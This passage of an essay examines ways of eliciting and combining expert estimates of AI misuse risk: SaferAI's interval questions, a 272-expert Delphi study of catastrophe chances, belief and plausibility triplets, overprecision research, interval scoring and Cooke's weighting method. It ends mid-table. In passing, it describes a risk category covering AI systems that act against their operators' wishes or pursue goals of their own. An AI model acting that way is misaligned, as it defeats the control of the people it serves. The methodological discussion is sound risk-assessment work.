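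A better answer may be that the four questions account for little of the time. The GCHQ experts gave 156 intervals each, or 312 numbers, which is more than the 200 that SaferAI's experts gave in a round. SaferAI's experts spent weeks because they also had to study benchmark tasks, imagine models that didn't yet exist, write explanations and discuss them. A developer in a hurry could keep the four questions and ask about ten important items instead of fifty. $90,000 for all nine scenarios would be a small sum for a leading AI company, so the shortage of willing experts is probably a bigger constraint than money.

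Fabien, a commenter on the forum post, objected to dividing the risk into small parts. He would instead show experts everything known about an AI model and ask them to estimate the yearly damage directly. They could then allow for effects that are left out when multiplying the estimates for each part, such as a surge of new attackers once an attack becomes profitable, or better defences once losses become serious. Jakub Krys, a researcher at SaferAI, replied that experts find narrow questions easier to think about and agree on, and that separate factors show where the risk comes from. He conceded that multiplying the parts might cancel out the benefit of asking narrow questions, and thought it would be worthwhile to compare the two methods directly.

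Fabien responded that easy agreement is a poor reason to prefer narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with how the organisers combined the steps, and the calculated range leaves that disagreement out. This seems right, and SaferAI's method makes it easy to check. Because the simulation keeps each expert's answers together, it can produce a separate total for each of the nine experts. An analyst could ask every expert the four questions about yearly harm before showing them that total. An expert whose direct answer is ten times the calculated one either made a mistake somewhere in the fifty estimates or knows about a route to harm that the model omits.

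## The case for full distributions and for belief and plausibility

SaferAI's four questions can't record the view of Expert C, who thinks the ransomware group's AI model will either usually fail or work nearly every time. C therefore considers 95 successful attacks out of 100 more likely than 60, which is C's midpoint. But any curve with a single peak at C's best guess of 35 makes 60 more likely than 95.

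C could instead divide probability among the possible outcomes, with as many peaks as C likes. A large panel on AI risk has already tried this. A more radical proposal, still only a suggestion in this field, is for C to report separately how much C doesn't know, using a quantity that isn't a probability.

### One hundred points over five levels

Saeri and colleagues ran their Delphi study of 272 experts from September to November 2025 and published it in June 2026. It covered 24 AI risks. For each risk, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years. Ten kinds of harm defined each level, including damage to privacy and to democratic norms. The table shows the two that are easiest to measure.

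| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss |
|---|---|---|
| Negligible | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 |
| Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million |
| Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million |
| Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion |
| Catastrophic | More than 1 million deaths | $100 billion or more |

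Experts divided their points once for a business-as-usual scenario, in which governments and organisations take no new measures against AI risks, and once for a scenario in which governments and organisations take pragmatic, cost-effective measures.

Each risk thus required ten numbers. Experts rated only risks in their own fields, about eight on average, so a typical expert would have given roughly 84 numbers about severity, compared with 312 for each GCHQ expert. Saeri and colleagues chose this format because asking for a single level would have hidden experts' uncertainty about the outcome.

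### What the panel expected

Three risks tied for the highest average severity, where negligible counts as 1 and catastrophic as 5:

| | Dangerous capabilities | Weapons and cyberattacks | Competitive dynamics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters | 120 | 84 | 68 |
| Average severity | 3.49 | 3.49 | 3.49 |
| Chance of catastrophe, business as usual | 21.5% | 21.0% | 16.6% |
| 95% interval for that average | 16.9% to 26.4% | 15.1% to 27.5% | 12.0% to 21.6% |
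| Chance of catastrophe with mitigations | 12% | 12% | 7% |

"Weapons and cyberattacks" is the category closest to misuse, since it covers people who deliberately use AI to do harm. "Dangerous capabilities" also includes harm from accidents and from systems that act against their operators' wishes. An AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could belong to both categories, so a reader can't simply add the two percentages. The chance of at least one of these catastrophes could be anywhere from 21.5%, if every weapons catastrophe also counts under dangerous capabilities, to 42.5%, if no catastrophe belongs to both.

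The average severity is a poor guide to the worst outcomes. Suppose one expert puts all 100 points on "substantial" and another puts 50 on "negligible" and 50 on "catastrophic". Both have an average severity of 3, but the first expects a loss of at most $100 million and the second expects at least $50 billion, 500 times as much. In the study, competitive dynamics (an AI race that leads companies or states to release unsafe systems) had the same average severity as the other two risks but a chance of catastrophe about five points lower. That gap may be partly due to chance, because the intervals overlap and different people rated each risk.

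Pragmatic mitigations nearly halved the chance of catastrophe for dangerous capabilities and for weapons and cyberattacks. The average severity of each of the 24 risks fell by about half a level or less, so the mitigations would have looked much less useful if the panel had rated only average severity. Saeri and colleagues described the mitigations briefly, and acknowledge that experts may have imagined different policies. They also point out that a high percentage has more room to fall than a low one.

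### Intervals that describe the panel

Like the error bars in the study of biological risk, the 95% intervals in the table show uncertainty about the panel's average, not each expert's own uncertainty. Saeri and colleagues calculated them by bootstrapping. Many times over, they drew a new panel at random from the actual raters, allowing the same rater to be drawn more than once, and calculated its average. The interval from 16.9% to 26.4% contains the middle 95% of these averages.

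With four times as many raters, the interval would have been about half as wide, from roughly 19% to 24%, even if no expert had become any surer. It would also be narrow if every expert had no idea what would happen and so put exactly 20 points on each level.

The intervals do allow a rough estimate of how much the experts disagreed. A 95% interval is about 3.92 standard errors wide, so for dangerous capabilities:

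standard error ≈ (26.4 − 16.9) / 3.92 ≈ 2.4 points

standard deviation of individual answers ≈ 2.4 × √120 ≈ 27 points

The same calculation for weapons and cyberattacks gives about 29 points. These are large spreads for answers that average 21 and can't go below zero. Some experts must have given catastrophe more than half their points, and many probably gave it only a few. Saeri and colleagues also report that experts' overall severity scores clustered around "substantial", but that experts differed sharply in the weight they put on catastrophe.

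The average is also easy to misread. MIT's *Delphi findings*, a guide to the study's charts, describes the bars as "the percentage who chose Catastrophic", although experts divided points among the levels instead of choosing one. The headline of International Business Times' *Scientists Were Asked About Top AI-Related Risks* (2026) makes a similar mistake when it says that one in five scientists think AI could develop dangerous capabilities. If 21.5% of the raters had given catastrophe all their points and the rest had given it none, the standard deviation would have been about 41, well above the actual 27. By coincidence, 21.6% of the experts named dangerous capabilities among their top three concerns in answer to a separate question.

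### Two peaks, and doubt about the points themselves

Some experts described beliefs that an interval would badly distort. One was more than 99.999% sure that the risk to the welfare of AI systems amounts to nothing, but thought that, if AI systems could suffer, the harm might be far worse than all factory farming. An interval covering both outcomes would run from negligible to catastrophic, and its midpoint would be "substantial", which this expert considers practically impossible.

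Another expert, discussing AI systems that pursue goals of their own, expected many narrower systems to cause smaller failures and so put more points on the middle outcomes. If the expert had expected the danger to come from one superintelligent system, they would have divided the points mainly between very good and very bad outcomes. Two people with these different expectations might give the same interval, but they would distribute their points differently.

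Experts can't use 100 points to express doubt about the points themselves. Suppose a malware analyst puts 20 points on each level because years of data support an even split, and a newcomer does the same because they see no reason to favour any level. Their answers are identical, but a new test of the model should change the newcomer's answer much more. The panel as a whole wasn't simply guessing, because its average severity was 3.49, well above the 3 that an even split gives. But its 21% for catastrophe is close to the 20% that an expert with no idea would give.

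Several experts who rated AI welfare said that their points reflected confusion about the question more than any view of the risk. Saeri and colleagues therefore left these ratings out of their main charts and warned readers not to treat the low scores as a judgement that the risk is unimportant.

### What counts as catastrophic

Experts may also have disagreed about the scale. In a trial run with six people, the catastrophic level started at $10 billion, but some AI-related risks already cost more than that each year. Saeri and colleagues raised the figure to $100 billion but left the top of the severe level at $10 billion. A loss of $50 billion therefore falls between the two levels, and one participant asked which to choose.

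One expert who rated weapons and cyberattacks wrote that attacks involving AI already cost far more than a catastrophic level of $20 billion a year, a figure presumably reached by dividing $100 billion by the five years. Anyone who adds up ordinary cybercrime in this way should put nearly all their points on "catastrophic", while someone who pictures one enormous attack may put very few there. Some of the 29-point spread could come from this difference in interpretation, and more evidence about AI would not remove that part.

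Saeri and colleagues also caution that harms at the same level of the scale may not be equally bad. The catastrophic level includes both $100 billion in losses and a million deaths, which would be equally bad only if a life were worth just $100,000. They suspect that permanent authoritarian rule, which is also at that level, may be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

The percentages summarise what experts believe, and Saeri and colleagues don't present them as calibrated frequencies. The participants were specialists in AI risk without a record of accurate forecasts. Some nominated themselves, and people may be especially worried about the fields they work in. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives a much lower figure, 0.3% by 2030, from another expert panel, but it defines catastrophe much more strictly.

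These caveats matter most when someone compares the percentages with a fixed limit. The panel put 18 of the 24 risks at 10% or more under business as usual. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks would call a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years "intolerable". But Saeri and colleagues use 10% in the paper as a reference level for comparing risks, and they warn that small changes to the scale could move a risk across it. The choice of experts matters too. The average estimate for false information was 12.8%, but its 95% interval runs from 8.9% to 18.1% and so extends below 10%.

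### A die with three unseen faces

An expert who is asked to divide 100 points has to assign all of them, even if the expert knows almost nothing. Lohn objects to this in a May 2026 brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Lohn thinks probability works well for chance variation but badly for ignorance, and that ignorance is the larger part of our uncertainty about AI catastrophes.

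Suppose someone has seen three faces of a six-sided die. One has a star, two are blank, and the other three are unknown. There are at least three reasonable answers to a question about rolling a star:

- **Belief** is how far the evidence supports a star. Only one face of the six definitely has one, so belief is 1/6.
- **Plausibility** is whatever the evidence doesn't rule out. Four faces could have a star, so plausibility is 4/6.
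- **Probability** is 1/3 if the unseen faces resemble the ones already seen, one of which has a star.

Lohn summarises this state of knowledge in a confidence triplet, [C, N, I]. For AI risk, C is certainty that a catastrophe will happen, N is certainty that it won't, and I is ignorance. The three add up to 1. For the die the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6], and the other quantities follow from it:

belief = C

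plausibility = C + I = 1 − N

probability = C / (C + N)

An expert can supply the triplet by answering how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is and how strong the evidence against it is. The remainder is ignorance. Lohn would ask these two questions in addition to the usual one about probability.

### Three ways to mean 25%

A forecaster's estimate of a 25% chance of catastrophe could rest on very different evidence. Lohn gives three possible triplets. The last column, which isn't in the brief, shows the probability if the analyst splits the ignorance equally between catastrophe and no catastrophe.

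| Triplet | Belief to plausibility | C / (C + N) | Ignorance split equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 0.25 to 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.001 to 0.997 | 0.25 | 0.499 |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 0.25 to 1 | 1 | 0.625 |

The expert with the first triplet knows everything relevant and considers a catastrophe fairly unlikely. The expert with the second has almost no evidence, but the little there is points against catastrophe by three to one. A policymaker who hears "25%" from both might pay for safeguards in the first case and for research in the second. Lohn suggests that the expert in the third case is using the word "probability" to express belief.

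The first two triplets have the same probability only because Lohn's formula leaves out ignorance. For the same reason, the third row gets a probability of 1, even though the evidence for a catastrophe is only modest and there is none against it. Splitting the ignorance equally avoids that result, but this is also an assumption, and it changes the die's probability from 0.33 to 0.42 with the same evidence. Lohn would see this as a reason to report belief and plausibility and leave the ignorance undivided.

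For a yes-or-no claim, this format is close to an interval rating. Suppose an expert gives the chance of a catastrophe as an interval from 0.001 to 0.997. The lower end is belief, the upper end is plausibility, and the width of 0.996 is ignorance. The midpoint of 0.499 is the probability if the ignorance is split equally between yes and no. An analyst could obtain a triplet from an ordinary interval rating if the expert was asked how much the evidence supports the claim and how much it leaves open. With the same evidence, an expert asked for a likely range might instead answer 0.1 to 0.4.

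Triplets could also show what people disagree about. The sceptical and concerned forecasters whose probabilities differed 250-fold could both have had a belief of 0.0005. If their triplets were [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] respectively, they would agree about the case for catastrophe but differ over the case against it and how much remains unknown. Lohn doubts this happened, because the two groups also gave different arguments for catastrophe, but nobody can check because the forecasters stated only probabilities.

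### Combining experts who disagree

For the die, belief and plausibility are the lowest and highest possible values of the probability, because the true chance of a star must lie between 1/6 and 4/6. But they may not bound the probability when an analyst combines judgments from experts who disagree.

Suppose two experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe and use the rest of their certainty to rule it out. Their triplets are [0.15, 0.85, 0] and [0.2, 0.8, 0]. The analyst multiplies each part of one triplet by each part of the other:

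both say catastrophe: 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03

both say no catastrophe: 0.85 × 0.8 = 0.68

conflict: 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.29

Two common rules differ in how they treat the conflict. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards the conflict and rescales the rest, which gives a belief of 0.03 / 0.71 ≈ 0.042. Plausibility is also 0.042, because neither expert admitted any ignorance. Under Yager's rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance, so belief is 0.03 and plausibility is 0.32.

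Dempster's rule gives a result lower than either expert's figure. If the true chance is between 15% and 20%, as both experts think, the combined "range" excludes it. The rule makes sense if each expert has separate evidence against catastrophe, since two independent reasons for doubt are stronger than one. But if both experts based their answers on the same historical record, the analyst has counted that record twice.

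The combined belief and plausibility also depend heavily on what the experts meant by their answers. The table shows both values for the same two experts under three readings.

| What the analyst assumes | Dempster's rule | Yager's rule |
|---|---|---|
| The remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance | 0.32 to 1 | 0.32 to 1 |
| They are certainty that no catastrophe will happen | 0.04 to 0.04 | 0.03 to 0.32 |
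| As in the second row, but each expert is only 30% reliable | 0.08 to 0.58 | 0.08 to 0.59 |

Belief varies about tenfold across the table, mostly because of the analyst's assumptions. An analyst who has only an expert's probability therefore shouldn't try to guess the triplet behind it.

Both rules also assume that the experts' evidence is independent, which is seldom true of a panel on AI misuse. Suppose ten experts read the same worrying test report, and each gives [0.15, 0, 0.85]. Either rule gives a combined belief of 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 0.80, although there is still only one report. For shared evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which is similar to averaging. With equal weights, the analyst multiplies the experts' values for each part of the triplet, takes the nth root for n experts, and rescales the results to add up to 1. The ten experts' combined belief would stay at 0.15. But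 one expert who gives C a value of exactly 0 makes the combined value 0, whatever the others think.

### Paradoxes and other objections

The best-known objection to Dempster–Shafer theory, also called evidence theory, concerns strong conflict. Lohn acknowledges that combining evidence can lead to paradoxes and cites a 1986 critique by Lotfi Zadeh, the founder of fuzzy set theory. A version for the ransomware question might look like this:

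| | Fewer than 20 attacks succeed | 20 to 80 succeed | More than 80 succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One expert | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Another expert | 0 | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| Combined by Dempster's rule | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the combined answer, an outcome that both experts thought almost impossible becomes certain, because it is the only one that neither had completely ruled out.

Defenders can reply that ordinary probability has the same problem, because Dempster's rule gives the same answer as Bayes' theorem, the standard way to update probabilities on new evidence, when no expert admits any ignorance. The mistake was to take the two zeros literally. If the analyst treats each expert as 90% reliable and assigns the other 10% to ignorance, the two extremes get about 0.47 each and the middle gets 0.01.

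Yager's rule also avoids the paradox, but it assigns 0.9999 to ignorance. This makes two experts who confidently contradict each other look like two who know nothing, so an analyst who uses this rule should report the conflict separately.

A more practical objection is that an expert can always give an answer that no later event could prove wrong. An answer of [0, 0, 1], for example, gives a belief of 0 and a plausibility of 1. Lohn accepts that these numbers, like probabilities of catastrophe, are attempts to "quantify the unknowable", but sees their main purpose as communicating risk better, with accuracy second. That is a reasonable defence when a policymaker wants to know whether to pay for more tests. It helps less when a developer must decide today, because a potential loss of $100 billion with a belief of 0.001 and a plausibility of 0.997 gives an expected loss between $100 million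 and $99.7 billion.

Critics can also point out that probability can express ignorance with a distribution over the unknown chance. For the die, someone could give separate probabilities to zero, one, two or three stars on the unseen faces. Lohn replies that people who do this usually have to assume the distribution's shape without evidence. Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who often criticizes evidence theory, still agrees that belief and plausibility suit the way people describe evidence. Belief and plausibility may be more useful for describing what experts know than for calculating what to do.

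Lohn doesn't recommend belief and plausibility for every question. Cyber intrusions are common enough to provide statistics, and analysts can break them down into steps, so ordinary probability often suits these questions. Measuring ignorance separately is probably more valuable for a kind of biological attack that nobody has carried out.

A panel could combine the two approaches by adding a sixth box, "can't tell", to the five levels of harm. The newcomer who put 20 points on each level could put all 100 in the box. An expert who knew a little could put 10 points on "catastrophic", 30 on the lower levels and 60 in the box, which would give "catastrophic" a belief of 0.10 and a plausibility of 0.70. The box would let experts record what they do know, which an ordinary "don't know" answer doesn't. The organisers would still have to check that people used it because they didn't know the risk,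 rather than because the question confused them.

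## Do wider intervals mark weaker knowledge?

Every format that goes beyond a single number relies on experts to judge their own ignorance. The midpoint-and-width method does so most directly. Expert B's width of 80 on the ransomware question should mean that B knows less than Expert A, whose width was 10. Supporters of the method could be making any of three claims:

- People draw wider intervals when a question gives them less to go on.
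- Wider intervals have midpoints further from the truth.
- Intervals contain the truth as often as the people who drew them say.

Interval width can respond to missing information without predicting error, and it can predict error even when the intervals miss the truth. Suppose an expert's interval is 10 points wide after reading all of a model's test results and 20 points wide after reading half of them. The width responds to the missing information, but if the midpoint is off by 30 points both times, it doesn't predict the size of the error. If the midpoint is off by 15 points and then by 30, the width does predict the size of the error, but neither interval contains the truth. Intervals can also contain the truth at the stated rate when their widths are uninformative. An expert asked for ten 90% ranges on a scale of 0 to 100 could achieve exactly 90% coverage by answering 0 to 100 nine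 times and giving one range that is sure to miss.

### When the experimenter controls the uncertainty

In their 63-question experiment, Ellerby and colleagues varied how wide a range the correct answer covered, how much information was visible and how clear the wording was.

In the easiest questions, participants copied the life expectancy ranges of eight pets from a chart, such as 15 to 20 years for a cat. The widths they drew had an average correlation of .89 with the widths on the chart, so people can evidently use the interval format.

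The next questions showed 35 blue and yellow marbles in five rows of seven. Participants estimated how many marbles in each row were blue, first when they could see one marble per row, then four, then all seven. In a mixed-effects model of the answers, both hidden marbles and differences between the visible rows made intervals wider. With six marbles per row out of sight and no visible differences, the typical width was:

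0.004 + 0.783 × 6/7 ≈ 0.68 of the scale, or 4.7 marbles

With six marbles hidden, the number of blue marbles in a row could have been anywhere in a range of 6. Ellerby and colleagues see participants' narrower intervals as overconfidence, but they are weak evidence of it. If each hidden marble is equally likely to be blue or yellow, between one and five of the six will be blue about 97% of the time, so a person could sensibly leave out the extremes for a single row. Participants' personal habits also accounted for about two fifths of the variation in interval width that the marbles did not explain.

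The remaining questions varied mostly in wording. The table gives the effect on width as partial eta squared, the share of variation that a change accounts for after setting aside variation due to other factors. By a common convention, a value of .14 or more is a large effect.

| What differed between questions | Effect on width |
|---|---|
| Familiar, rare or invented words in "How well does this word describe you?" | .61 |
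| Temperature in England in a named month, or at no stated time | .32 |
| One activity, or two joined by "and" | .27 |
| Blue marbles that were plain, shaded into green or patterned | .27 |
| Counting "vehicles" or "cars" in a picture | .16 |

One question asked participants to increase a recycling rate of 10% "by 50%", which could mean to 15% or to 60%. Their intervals were on average three times as wide as when the rate doubled, but, contrary to expectation, the difference was not statistically significant (p = .161). Most participants had settled on one meaning without noticing the other, and only a minority drew a range from 15 to 60.

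Interval widths therefore respond well to doubts that people notice. In most of these questions, people could easily tell what information they lacked, since anyone can count covered marbles or recognise an unfamiliar word. A security expert judging a new AI model cannot see what is missing in the same way.

### Sweets and penguins

A harder test is whether wider answers are also less accurate, and Ellerby and Wagner got opposite results from two studies. In the experiment with the jar of sweets, the width of a range did not predict how far its midpoint was from the truth (p = .338), and the estimated relationship was slightly negative, with wider ranges having midpoints closer to the truth.

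Ellerby and Wagner suggest that people had little reason to try hard, because the prize was awarded by random draw, or that nobody could be very sure, because some sweets were hidden. A shared bias may also have contributed. The jar held 106 yellow sweets, but the average midpoint was about 64. When nearly everyone errs in the same direction, it is hard to tell who is wrong from the widths of their ranges. Forecasts of when AI would match virologists also had a shared bias.

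The later study changed the task and the prize. Twenty-two people at an online workshop estimated the number of penguins in four photographs, and A$100 went to whoever gave the most ranges that contained the right number. This time wider ranges did have larger errors (p = .005). The relationship weakened as estimates grew:

extra error per extra point of width = 0.768 − 0.005 × estimate

For an estimate of 50 penguins, each extra point of width went with about half a point more error. For an estimate of about 150, width was unrelated to error, and one of the photographs contained 212 penguins. The study also can't separate the effect of the prize from the effect of being able to count more carefully. This distinction matters for AI misuse because a developer can pay experts to try harder but often can't give them anything to count.

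If narrow ranges are more accurate, giving them more weight should improve a group's estimate. Ellerby and Wagner didn't calculate such an average. They infer that it would not have helped with the sweets but could have helped with the penguins. Better evidence comes from a review of 15 experiments by Lyon, Wintle and Burgman, which Park and Budescu (2015), in *Aggregating multiple probability intervals to improve calibration*, summarise. One of its two most accurate methods weights each midpoint by:

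(1 − width as a share of the scale) × stated confidence

Suppose two experts are both 80% confident, one in a range of 40 to 50 and the other in a range of 50 to 100. Their midpoints are 45 and 75, and the plain average is 60. The narrower interval gets a weight of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 and the wider one gets 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, so the weighted average is about 56. In the review, this method was one of the two top performers, but every other method also beat the plain average, and the other top performer ignored width and only discarded outliers. Weighting by width seems to help, though perhaps no more than ordinary data cleaning does.

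In a smaller study, wider ranges did not consistently go with larger errors. Kenyeres, Abonyi and Kummer (2025), in *Probabilistic or possibilistic expert knowledge modeling?*, asked ten students, standing in for experts, to give ranges for nine percentages describing a waste-sorting system. They had in mind the Dunning–Kruger effect, the finding that people who know little about a subject may overrate their knowledge of it. If it applied here, the people who knew least could give the narrowest ranges. The correlation between range width and error was strong for one quantity and moderate for four, but for two of those four, wider ranges went with smaller errors.

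With ten people, though, a correlation has to exceed about .63 to be distinguishable from zero at the usual 5% level, so most of these results could be chance. The study shows how little an analyst can learn about the link between knowledge and range width from one question and a panel of ten, which is about the size of SaferAI's. It doesn't establish that ignorant people give narrow ranges.

Kenyeres and colleagues also compared two ways of combining the ranges. One spreads each person's probability evenly over their range, so a narrow range gives more weight to each value inside it. The other treats every value inside a range as fully possible, so the range's width doesn't affect the weight. The first method did better on quantities where narrow ranges were more accurate (a correlation of .73), as the arithmetic nearly guarantees. To use this result, an analyst would have to know beforehand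 whether narrower ranges are more accurate in their own panel.

### Habit and subject matter

Interval width could also reflect a person's habit of drawing wide or narrow ranges. In *Measuring the variability of personality traits with interval responses* (Kloft, Snijder and Heck, 2024), people described their own behaviour by setting the two ends of a range with sliders. The widths were fairly stable when people answered again, with a reliability of at least .73. But widths on questions about extraversion correlated at .94 or higher with widths on questions about conscientiousness. Someone whose sociability varies a lot may still be consistently tidy, so the near-perfect correlation suggests such a habit.

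Estimation problems gave a more encouraging result. *Discriminant validity of interval response formats* (Kloft and Heck, 2024) used 92 questions from seven tasks and found no strong general tendency to give wide or narrow intervals across tasks. Widths on the two personality scales were again correlated. *The Interval Consensus Model* (Kloft, Siepe and Heck, 2025) reports that widths for forecasting votes, judging pictures, estimating health risks and interpreting words like "likely" grouped roughly by task.

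Rating an AI misuse scenario is much more like estimating a health risk than describing one's own character, so this result is encouraging for the midpoint-and-width method. It doesn't rule out habit within a task, because a person who knows a lot about some health risks and little about others might still give wide ranges for all of them, and the widths would form the same group. Analysts therefore still need to separate rater effects from item effects on width. The result also suggests that a virologist's caution about laboratory questions may be a poor guide to their caution about cyber attacks.

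### Ranges that are too narrow

Even if the widest ranges belong to the least certain answers, all the ranges may be too narrow, a bias psychologists call overprecision. *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) cites several studies in which people's 90% ranges for quantities such as the length of the Nile contained the right answer less than half the time.

Soll and Klayman (2004) found that the problem depends heavily on how the researcher asks. They asked some people for both ends of an 80% range at once. Others separately gave a value they were 90% sure the truth was above and one they were 90% sure it was below, in either order. Logically, the two versions ask for the same range. *The case for overconfidence is overstated*, an essay Matthew Mandelkern co-wrote, gives the results, and the table shows them beside two others. The last column is a rough calculation that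 assumes errors follow a bell curve.

| Who gave the ranges, and how | Stated chance | Share containing the truth | Width compared with the width needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soll and Klayman, both ends at once | 80% | 39% | 40% |
| Soll and Klayman, each end separately | 80% | 57% | 62% |
| Typical result according to McKenzie and colleagues | 90% | about 50% | 41% |
| Speirs-Bridge and colleagues, subject experts | 80% | 68% | 78% |

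Soll and Klayman report that ranges were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. A smaller part of the problem is that widths vary from question to question for no good reason. Suppose someone's 80% ranges have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. The narrow ones would contain the truth 48% of the time and the wide ones 95%, for an average of about 71%. The average falls below 80% because narrowing a range reduces its chance of containing the truth more than widening it by the same amount increases that chance.

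Asking for the two ends of the interval separately probably helps because people search their memory twice. Park and Budescu describe a version that adds a question about a middle value, which gives people a third chance to think. That version also improved calibration.

In *Overconfidence in interval estimates*, McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, for 90% intervals on questions about the IT industry and the university. Each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other. Experts' intervals had midpoints closer to the truth but were also narrower. These two effects cancelled, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. An analyst could have used width to tell which group knew more, but taking the 90% literally would have greatly overestimated how often either group's intervals contained the truth.

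*Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts* (Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues, 2010) reports three studies of experts making predictions in their own fields. Forty-five epidemiologists and public health experts predicted rates of infectious disease, and 34 ecologists and biologists predicted populations of marine invertebrates. On average, their 80% ranges contained the true value 11.9 percentage points less often than they should have (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 20.3). Experts were less overconfident when they stated their own confidence after giving a range, as in the four questions that SaferAI later used, than when the level was fixed in advance. The difference was 0.61 standard deviations (confidence interval 0.04 to 1.18), so the true benefit could be large or close to nothing.

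The last question plausibly helps because people seem to be better at judging a range they already have than at producing one for a requested confidence level. *Inferring uncertainty from interval estimates* describes an experiment by Teigen and Jørgensen in which people produced 90% ranges and then judged how often those ranges would contain the truth. Their answers were much lower than 90%, for example 50%, which is about right.

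Full distributions also do well on this test. Park and Budescu report that Haran, Moore and Morewedge asked people to predict the temperature in Pittsburgh a month ahead. Some divided their probability among nine temperature bands, much as Saeri and colleagues' experts divided 100 points among levels of harm. Those who used the bands were better calibrated than those who gave a range or its two ends.

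This evidence is a problem for the ellipse, because experts draw both ends of the range in one movement. Ellerby and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to be more overconfident when they give a range in a single step, and suggest a follow-up question about confidence where it matters. An ellipse has no stated confidence, but an analyst can still test how often an expert's ellipses contain the truth. If they contain the answer to 11 of 20 test questions, the analyst could reasonably treat that expert's other ellipses on similar questions as 55% ranges.

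### Scoring a range

The penguin prize gave people a reason to draw wide ranges. It went to the person with the most ranges containing the right number, and width mattered only as a tie-break. Someone who drew 0 to 300 for every photograph would have scored four out of four and lost only to someone who also scored four with narrower ranges. Rewarding narrowness alone would have the opposite problem, because it would encourage people to overstate their confidence.

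The interval score balances the two. For an 80% range, lower is better, and:

score = width + 10 × distance from the truth to the nearest end, if the truth is outside the range

Suppose the truth is 50. A range of 20 to 40 has a width of 20 and misses by 10, so it scores 20 + 10 × 10 = 120. A range of 10 to 60 contains the truth, so its score is just its width, 50. The wider range gets the better (lower) score here, but a range of 0 to 100 would have scored 100, and a range of 45 to 55 would have scored only 10.

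The multiplier is 2 divided by the stated chance that the truth falls outside the range, so it is 2 / 0.20 = 10 for an 80% range and 2 / 0.10 = 20 for a 90% range. With a multiplier of 10, raising the upper end by one point always adds 1 to the score, but subtracts 10 if the truth lies beyond it. Raising it therefore improves the expected score as long as the expert sees more than a 10% chance that the truth is higher. The same holds at the lower end, so experts get their best expected score by leaving a 10% chance on each side, which is an honest 80% range.

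If Experts A and B both meant their answers to the ransomware question as 80% ranges, B's range of 20 to 100 scores 80 whenever it contains the true number. A's range of 55 to 65 scores 10 if it contains the true number, and more than 80 only if it misses by more than 7. A gets the better, lower score if the true number is between 48 and 72. One question can't show which expert judges their own knowledge better, because a lucky guess and real expertise get the same score. The average score over many questions is informative if the analyst puts the quantities on a common scale. Otherwise, a single question about dollars would outweigh all the questions measured in percentages.

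### Cooke's method

In *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), the mathematician Roger Cooke set out a method for weighting experts using their answers to calibration questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts don't. The analyst mixes them with the questions of interest, and for each question an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

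Over 20 calibration questions, a perfectly calibrated expert should expect the truth to fall below their lowest value once, between the lowest and middle values nine times, between the middle and highest values nine times, and above the highest once. The calibration score is the probability that such an expert's results would, by luck, differ from these counts by at least as much as the results being scored. Counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 give a score of about 0.62, while counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 give about 0.006.

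Cooke multiplies the calibration score by a second score that rewards narrow distributions, and the product is the expert's weight. Calibration usually affects the weight more. In the example, calibration alone gives one expert about 100 times the weight of the other, although the low scorer's 90% ranges contained the truth 12 times out of 20. That is 60%, compared with the 50% that McKenzie and colleagues call typical. Analysts can also drop anyone whose calibration score falls below a cut-off.

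The method addresses the concern that wide ranges may reflect temperament, because it gives less weight to both timid and boastful experts. Its weakness is that it assumes performance on the calibration questions carries over to the other questions. Kloft and Heck found that widths differ by task, which suggests choosing calibration questions from the same field as the questions of interest, and preferably of the same kind. This is hard for a panel on AI misuse, because the most important questions have no known answers.

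### SaferAI's comparison with the group

Murray and colleagues had no known answers to check estimates against, so they compared their nine cyber-security experts with one another. For each expert, they calculated the rank correlation across estimates between the width of the expert's range and the distance of the expert's best guess from the group's mean. The correlation is high if the expert's ranges are widest for the estimates furthest from the group. The reasoning is that people should become less sure when they find that equally informed colleagues disagree with them.

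The correlations ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. Some experts were therefore much less certain when they disagreed with the panel, but at least one was nearly as confident when disagreeing as when agreeing.

Murray and colleagues call this coherence to consensus and are clear that it doesn't measure calibration. Suppose the panel's mean is 60 for both the ransomware question and another question. One expert answers 58 on the ransomware question, with a range of 55 to 62, and 30 on the other, with a range of 5 to 75. These answers are perfectly coherent, but if the truth is 25 both times, the narrow range that agreed with the group misses it. An expert who has tested the model and privately knows that it can't do a certain step would be right to give a narrow range far from everyone else's, but would lose coherence by doing so.

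The numbers need careful reading even as a measure of coherence, because differences in stated confidence affect interval width and can blur the comparison. Dollar estimates of damage also have larger widths and distances from the mean than probabilities do, which could produce a positive correlation even if the expert showed no humility. Anyone repeating the test should first convert all ranges to the same confidence level, then calculate the correlation separately for each factor.

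A low coherence score is best used to start a conversation. If an expert is certain of a rating that no other expert shares, a facilitator can ask what that expert knows that the others don't.

### AI questions with early answers

Scoring experts on AI misuse requires questions that resolve within months and still resemble the judgement a developer needs. The table lists some candidates.

| Question | When the answer is available | What it tests |
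|---|---|---|
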